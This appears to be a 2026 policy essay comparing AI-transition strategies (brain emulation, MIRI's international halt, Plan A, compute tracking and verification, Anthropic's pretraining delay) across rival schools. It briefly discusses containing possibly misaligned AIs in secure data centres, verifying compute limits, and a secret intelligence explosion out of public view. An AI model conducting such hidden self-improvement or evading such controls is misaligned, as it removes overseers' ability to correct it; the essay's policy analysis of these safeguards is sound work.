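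A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, estimates that each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe, so the wiring diagram would fit into roughly 2 petabytes. The raw images would take up about 500,000 times as much.

An emulation needs more than the brain's wiring, because a brain changes as it works. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron passes on a signal within milliseconds, but not how experience alters synapses over hours and days. Existing methods that show individual synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can photograph the same synapse before and after it changes. Without rules for how synapses change, an emulation could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn or form memories.

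### Why pessimists want it

Pessimists expect an AGI built from scratch to have goals that nobody chose and nobody can correct. An emulated person would start with human values because the software copies a human. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* accepts this part of the argument, although it opposes the research overall. It suggests that such a person could think faster than biological humans, improve their own mind and perhaps find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. It considers this dangerous, because the person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but worth the risk if the alternative is probable extinction.

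People close to the pessimists have looked seriously at brain emulation. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI discussed a crash programme with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the field's 2008 roadmap. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, also came to the subject mainly because of AI risk. But in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons is less sure that emulation would help, given how fast AI is developing.

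The 2026 memo questions whether emulations would be trustworthy. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a single amino acid change in one enzyme can alter how a person thinks or feels, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". Researchers can also inspect and test a language model far more easily than a copied brain.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

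Researchers can now map the complete wiring of small brains, but recording what every neuron does is harder. The table combines figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | all, in about ten individuals | about 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | under a million | whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | about 80% |
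| Fruit fly | 140,000 | all | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% | about 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth | tiny samples from patients |

A newer map of a male fly's nervous system covers 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a software copy of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The copy has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't remember anything.

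The brain's size is less of an obstacle to emulation than one might expect. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. But this tested the computers more than it copied anyone's mind, because the team had to guess the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

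The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost per neuron of about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that checking the tracing by hand would cost $7–21 billion. New software needs about 80 times less human checking, and Schons now thinks it possible to map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million.

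A map is only part of an emulation, though. Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2008 roadmap gave about a 50% chance of success by 2064.

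Earlier projects give some reason for caution. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, took over goals from a simulation effort that began in 2005. According to the State of Brain Emulation 2025 website, several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Stanford researchers now plan a "digital twin" of the human brain, based on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a well-funded programme could visibly affect the field.

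### Speeding up AI

The most serious objection comes from within the pessimistic school. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that nobody can emulate a whole brain without first emulating parts of it. Those parts would include some of what makes humans intelligent, and AI companies could use them long before anyone had a trustworthy digital person. The essay argues that solving nearly all of the problem would be wonderful, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range. It cites Flourish, a company with $500 million that is already searching for the brain's core algorithm.

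Researchers might hope to avoid the hardest neuroscience by training a model to fill in whatever they can't measure. The essay argues that this makes the result more capable but no more human, which removes the reason for copying a brain.

One reader agreed about programmes that aim for a full emulation, but defended mapping whole brains. The cortex seems to run one learning algorithm, so small studies have already measured most of what a large map would reveal about it. Human drives such as compassion and loneliness depend on a few thousand distinct groups of cells deeper in the brain, and laboratories characterise only about ten of these a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and a map would show which groups to study first. The reader thought this could teach people how to give an AI good motives, at a small risk of speeding up AGI. The essay's author replied that alignment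 researchers had often been wrong when they promised that the benefits of such work would outweigh the risk, and that funders couldn't tell when such a promise was right.

The 2026 memo tries to measure the effect. It guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying these gives

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021

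or about 0.8 days of a year's progress, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The memo gets its 3% by looking at past breakthroughs, which is weak evidence against the essay, because its author agrees that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far and expects this to change only as emulation gets close. So the estimate is more convincing for early work on flies and fish than for a programme that nearly succeeds with humans.

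Under Ngo's rule, it matters who makes this objection. Gradualists would count a day's acceleration as a tiny loss, and the normal-technology school might welcome it. The pessimists would mind, and if they decide that the research brings extinction closer, emulation fails the rule because it is no longer their best chance. If they remain divided, the decision-maker has to choose whether to treat them as one school or two. If they count as two, one half could veto the option the other half favours.

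### The welfare of emulated people

Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics out of their report, and the memo does not discuss whether emulations would have moral status. But the memo mentions two moral problems in passing: the scan kills the person, at least temporarily, and anyone training a cheaper copy might have to run the emulation through years of experience to produce the data.

If an emulation can suffer, a faulty one might be in great distress and unable to say so, and its owner could copy it, run it without rest or delete it. A school that gives this even a modest probability could reasonably score a human emulation far below −5. High costs would limit the number of victims at first. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, so 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run about 20.

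This harm arises only near the end of the programme, so a funder could pay for the earlier work on flies, fish and perhaps mice. It could promise not to scan a human until the schools have agreed on how to treat an emulated person. The animal work also raises welfare questions, but laboratories already face most of them.

### The money

At $100 million, the first stage would cost about 5% of what is being spent on AI safety this year, which does the gradualists little harm if the money is new. The normal-technology school would also get some benefit, since doctors hope to test psychiatric treatments on brain models. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a human emulation, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than any private funder of AI safety spends.

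The memo's own estimate of the benefit has three steps:

1. There is about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that governments would agree on a global moratorium long enough to build them.
2. In that case, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points.
3. Spending $100 million now would make it about 0.3% more likely that they arrive in time.

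Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points. The memo concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere, although a $10 million investment might be worthwhile. But on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for the US government, spending $100 million would break even if it achieved about a twentieth of that reduction. The programme could therefore be poor value for a foundation with better projects to fund but still acceptable as public spending.

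### Whether it can arrive in time

The 0.3% in the last step is so low because of timing. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. *Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that the technology seems far off, but suggests that the research might bring benefits earlier through brain-computer interfaces, which could also help with alignment. That would be useful, but it would not provide the digital people that pessimists were hoping for.

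AGI could speed up the work, though much of it involves living cells and chemistry. The memo allows 3–12 months to work out how neurons change, 2–4 months to test the method on mice and 2–4 months to scan a human. These steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so they would take 7–20 months in total. The first emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed and cost $20,000–80,000 an hour. By then, AI systems would do the same thinking far more cheaply.

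Emulation therefore helps only if people stop developing AI while they wait for it. The memo models a moratorium with a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulations that take *T* months to build. Finishing Δ months earlier matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed in that interval. For a small Δ, the chance of this is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T. With *T* at 12 months and an acceleration of 0.3 months, which is what the memo expects $100 million to buy, the result is 0.3 / (12e), or about 0.9%. The memo lowers this to 0.3% because a real moratorium is unlikely to last exactly the length of time that makes the money most useful. A stable one would allow emulation to arrive without the extra money, and a very fragile one would end too soon either way.

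Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. Such a composite may be good enough for research on depression, but pessimists wanted to copy particular people they trust, which would take even longer.

A full emulation programme therefore fails the rule in 2026 unless it comes with a halt, and it fails by the pessimists' own standard, whether or not anyone else objects. The first stage, on small brains, would probably pass the harm test if it were funded with new money. It may also count as a best shot, depending on how likely the pessimists think a long halt is. Those who expect a halt to last for decades could still rank it near the top, while those who expect AGI within a few years would do better to spend the money on securing a halt.

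## Restrictions on AI development

A halt to AI development is the hardest case for Ngo's rule because it would bind everyone, including the people who think it a mistake, whereas taking part in a brain emulation programme is voluntary.

### MIRI's proposed halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop progress toward superintelligence. The draft agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval and on-site inspectors between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not exceed 10²⁴.

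The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below what developers already use to train models. By 2025 they had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one above the limit.

Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their peak speed they would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking them is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only one company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs.

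Limits on computation wouldn't be effective for long by themselves. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. MIRI's team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

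The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems. MIRI's team considers a race toward superintelligence worse than the agreement, but concedes that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, put secrets at risk during inspections, cost industry and investors money, and open some paths to authoritarian rule.

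### The case against limiting who can build AI

Like Ngo, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that evidence is unlikely to reconcile the schools (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want governments to prefer policies that would be helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is a no-regret test, so it is stricter than Ngo's rule.

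They argue that nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, fails this test. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people and organisations that use it for their own ends, and having fewer suppliers makes those dangers worse. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. When many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. And if someone steals the model, a society that relied on keeping AI scarce may have neglected its other defences.

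Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise would remove the conflict. Containing a superintelligence requires central control, but protecting society from people who misuse AI requires spreading power, often by spreading AI itself. A licensing law that kept the market open would probably not stop a determined company from building a superintelligence.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to MIRI's proposal. A worldwide halt would forbid everyone from building stronger AI, so no licensed company would gain a monopoly on it. But the companies that already own the best models would probably stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted, because a newcomer could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP to train a competitor to models that took more than ten times as much.

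In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency decree. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs. A halt clearly shows the first two, but it could avoid the third if legislatures ratified the treaty.

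Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could work because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they note that freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months.

MIRI answers that advanced chips are the bottleneck. This seems right for the largest models over the next few years, and a worldwide halt would also stop the leaders that everyone else follows. But both sides agree that training gets cheaper every year. MIRI concludes that governments must restrict research, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions would have to become ever harsher. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because it feared criminals would use it, and investigated a programmer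 for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

### The objection from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds that don't depend on how much damage a policy does. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill. Those scholars didn't share the bill's unstated premises, so they thought it exceeded the government's authority.

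Ngo's rule does not obviously account for this objection, because a restriction can be illegitimate even if it does very little harm. The normal-technology school could count the violation itself as a large harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how to quantify it. A government could instead treat legitimacy as a separate requirement and refuse to coerce anyone based on one school's beliefs. The rule would then apply mainly to spending and voluntary measures.

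The objection has less force against the belief that AI is dangerous than against the belief that a halt is necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. People who share that fear can reasonably reject the belief that companies are developing AI safely, yet they bear the risk if that belief is false. Governments restrict many activities that endanger bystanders. But someone can accept the danger and still reasonably think that better security, alignment research or slower development would be enough, and a halt would override that judgement for decades.

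### How much harm a halt would do

The normal-technology school holds that AI's benefits arrive over decades, as people build products and change their habits. If so, stopping progress might do less harm, because people could go on benefiting from existing models long afterwards. MIRI's draft also permits specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and tools for medical diagnosis.

On the other hand, the draft forbids anyone to use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, which could hinder new products. It would also have researchers investigated and most of the world's AI chips inspected. In the invented example, the normal-technology school scored strict licensing at −60. A halt seems unlikely to score better than that, let alone stay within a tolerance of 5.

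MIRI responds to the charge that a halt would be authoritarian by arguing that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence and manages to align it, MIRI argues, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument for anyone who expects superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one that could give anyone this kind of power. By their standards, a halt would create new powers of surveillance without preventing any harm.

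MIRI's reply about resilience is stronger, because it concerns dangers that both schools recognise. MIRI argues that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent, and that attackers may get the new tools first even where defenders would win in the end. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without controlling AI. They accept that the transition won't be smooth, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

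The pessimists could reply that any such loss is small compared with what they hope to prevent. Suppose a minister gives their worldview 10% credence and, on that view, a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 90% to 45%. The halt then lowers the overall chance by 4.5 percentage points, saving an expected 360 million lives. A minister following Ngo's rule would ignore this figure, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that nobody has the comparable past cases or precise model needed to derive such probabilities, and that nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely.

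A halt therefore fails the rule as long as the normal-technology school counts as credible. Some people who take the danger seriously would also object. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

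### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity for good defences and good policy, for example by funding research on risks, requiring transparency and hiring technical experts into government
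- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as releasing models openly and having several regulators compete

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that every school can support them. They say the fourth could do harm if they are wrong about superintelligence, so it fails the test they apply to nonproliferation. They still recommend that governments pursue these measures cautiously, while becoming better prepared to change course. A government could merge competing regulators again, but it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

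Under Ngo's rule, each side can block what the other wants most. The normal-technology school can block a halt, and the pessimists can block open releases of the most capable models.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have made little progress even on measures everyone supports. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is easier because the executive branch can do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments don't invest in resilience now, they may later have to take measures that cost more and work less well.

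### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make, and trace existing chips through customer records and electricity use. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

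Unlike MIRI, the group wants AI to keep improving. Both countries would follow the same rising limit on AI capability, and everyone in the world could use the resulting models. They would pause development in the mid-2030s, with AI at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They would then have billions of these AIs work on alignment, in data centres secure enough to contain them even if they were misaligned.

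Alexander gives several reasons not to go slower. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might build a decisive military AI after a decade or more. Training also takes less and less computing power, so eventually anyone with a few hidden supercomputers could do it. All this makes it doubtful that MIRI's halt could last for decades, though MIRI would reply that the ban on research is meant to stop training from needing less computing power.

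The direct cost is modest. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Diplomatic agreement is a bigger obstacle. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept.

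The AI Futures Project puts a secret Chinese programme's chance of success below 10% in its scenario and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing America down would be a gain even if the secret programme failed.

Plan A would do less harm than a halt by the normal-technology school's standards, because people would keep getting better models. But two governments would decide how capable AI may become, the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Alexander tells the plan's critics that they would get cures for major diseases by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year in return. Only people who already expect AI to be that powerful will count this as a benefit. Alexander writes that if AI only produces a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of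 this matters much. Under Ngo's rule it matters a great deal, because the normal-technology school expects something close to that outcome and would judge the plan's harm on that basis.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a workshop that July, where participants tried to find firm disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed. The statement makes eleven points, of which the last six concern policy:

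- Alignment is unsolved, so people should invest in research on it and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
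- A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

None of these is the measure that either side favours most. The list doesn't call for a halt, a treaty with China or a limit on computation, nor for open models or competing regulators. The point about AI spreading through the economy is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, but the signatories add that they aren't recommending haste. So the statement is a list of no-regret measures, and Ngo's rule adds nothing to it.

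Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the statement that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do) arrives within the next decade. So in that case, they would no longer defend their objections to a halt on the same grounds.

### Building the capacity to halt

A government can prepare to halt AI development without halting it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls the ability to restrain development when safety requires it "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he treats it as one of three things people need to develop advanced AI safely, along with progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risks.

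To restrict AI development, a government would have to know where the chips are, verify what they are doing and have the legal power to stop a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such a system as a "Compute Pause Button". States could restrict access to chips through licences and export controls, or configure the hardware so that large clusters need authorisation to exceed a set limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years. They would first need to design and install special hardware.

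In the first stage of MIRI's suggested path, the United States and China track chips and AI research at home, share some information and begin work on verification. Next, they set up secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after that.

The direct harm is small because a government could leave ordinary computers alone. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. Some critics still called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon", which *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes as one of the most common objections to the plan. A government could reduce this concern by setting the threshold well above MIRI's 16 chips, which is low enough to cover a well-funded university laboratory.

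The indirect harm is larger, because a government that can easily halt AI is more likely to do so. Suppose the normal-technology school would lose 1 point from the tracking and 80 from a halt. If the new capacity raises the probability of a halt by *q*, the school's expected loss is

1 + 80*q*

This stays within a tolerance of 5 only if *q* is at most 5%. That limit is hard to meet, since the pessimists want the capacity because it makes a halt more likely.

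The limit is less demanding if governments would otherwise react crudely to a crisis. They can already act abruptly. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a scare that leads to clumsy restrictions, which the normal-technology school would count as a loss of 60 points, and that better information would let officials act more precisely, reducing the loss to 30. The school's expected loss then falls from 12 points to 6. Tracking takes 1 point off that gain, leaving the school 5 points better off than the baseline, so *q* could be as high as 12.5%.

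A law could also make any halt conditional on evidence that strong AGI is near. If the normal-technology school is right, such evidence should rarely appear, so the halt would rarely happen. However, MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that governments have to act before developers train it, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of it. Triggering the halt early will produce false alarms, but triggering it late may not prevent the harm that the pessimists fear.

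Legislators could write the trigger for a halt into the law, require a separate vote before any halt, and let the powers expire unless renewed. This would partly meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that people who propose extraordinary measures say where they would draw the line. With these limits, the capacity to halt could pass the harm test that a halt itself fails. A 2026 list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, already includes verification technology and better state capacity.

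No single government can bring about a worldwide halt, so building the capacity for one may be among the most valuable things it can do by the pessimists' standards. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some pessimists would disagree. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating either Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

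Governments have taken a few preparatory steps. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China would begin talks by November. Amodei mentions a hotline between them for reporting incidents, which resembles the secure channels in MIRI's second stage. On 29 September six American companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that its commitments are voluntary. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president opposed closer cooperation with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

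### Anthropic's delay

A company can also restrict itself, which avoids the objection from legitimacy. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

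Lifland reports that delaying the pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. The delay therefore does almost no harm by the other schools' standards, but no pessimist would consider a few days their best chance. Its main value is whatever Anthropic does in the meantime to improve security and alignment.

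One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between models. Another defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone makes things worse if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does. That holds only if a rival would otherwise take Anthropic's place and Anthropic's presence doesn't speed everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it does speed them up. In his view, the company races toward superintelligence to set an example of safety, and its rivals copy both the racing and the safety.

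Amodei also proposed a more effective and less disruptive measure, which would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that applying this to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

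The normal-technology school would lose little from such a rule, because companies could still sell the new model while they waited. The waiting period would also make it harder to carry out a secret intelligence explosion, which both sides want to prevent. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period, which would help the pessimists more and still let customers use the model. People who fear a Chinese lead would lose the most. Amodei puts the American advantage at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and a waiting period that bound only American companies would use up part of it.
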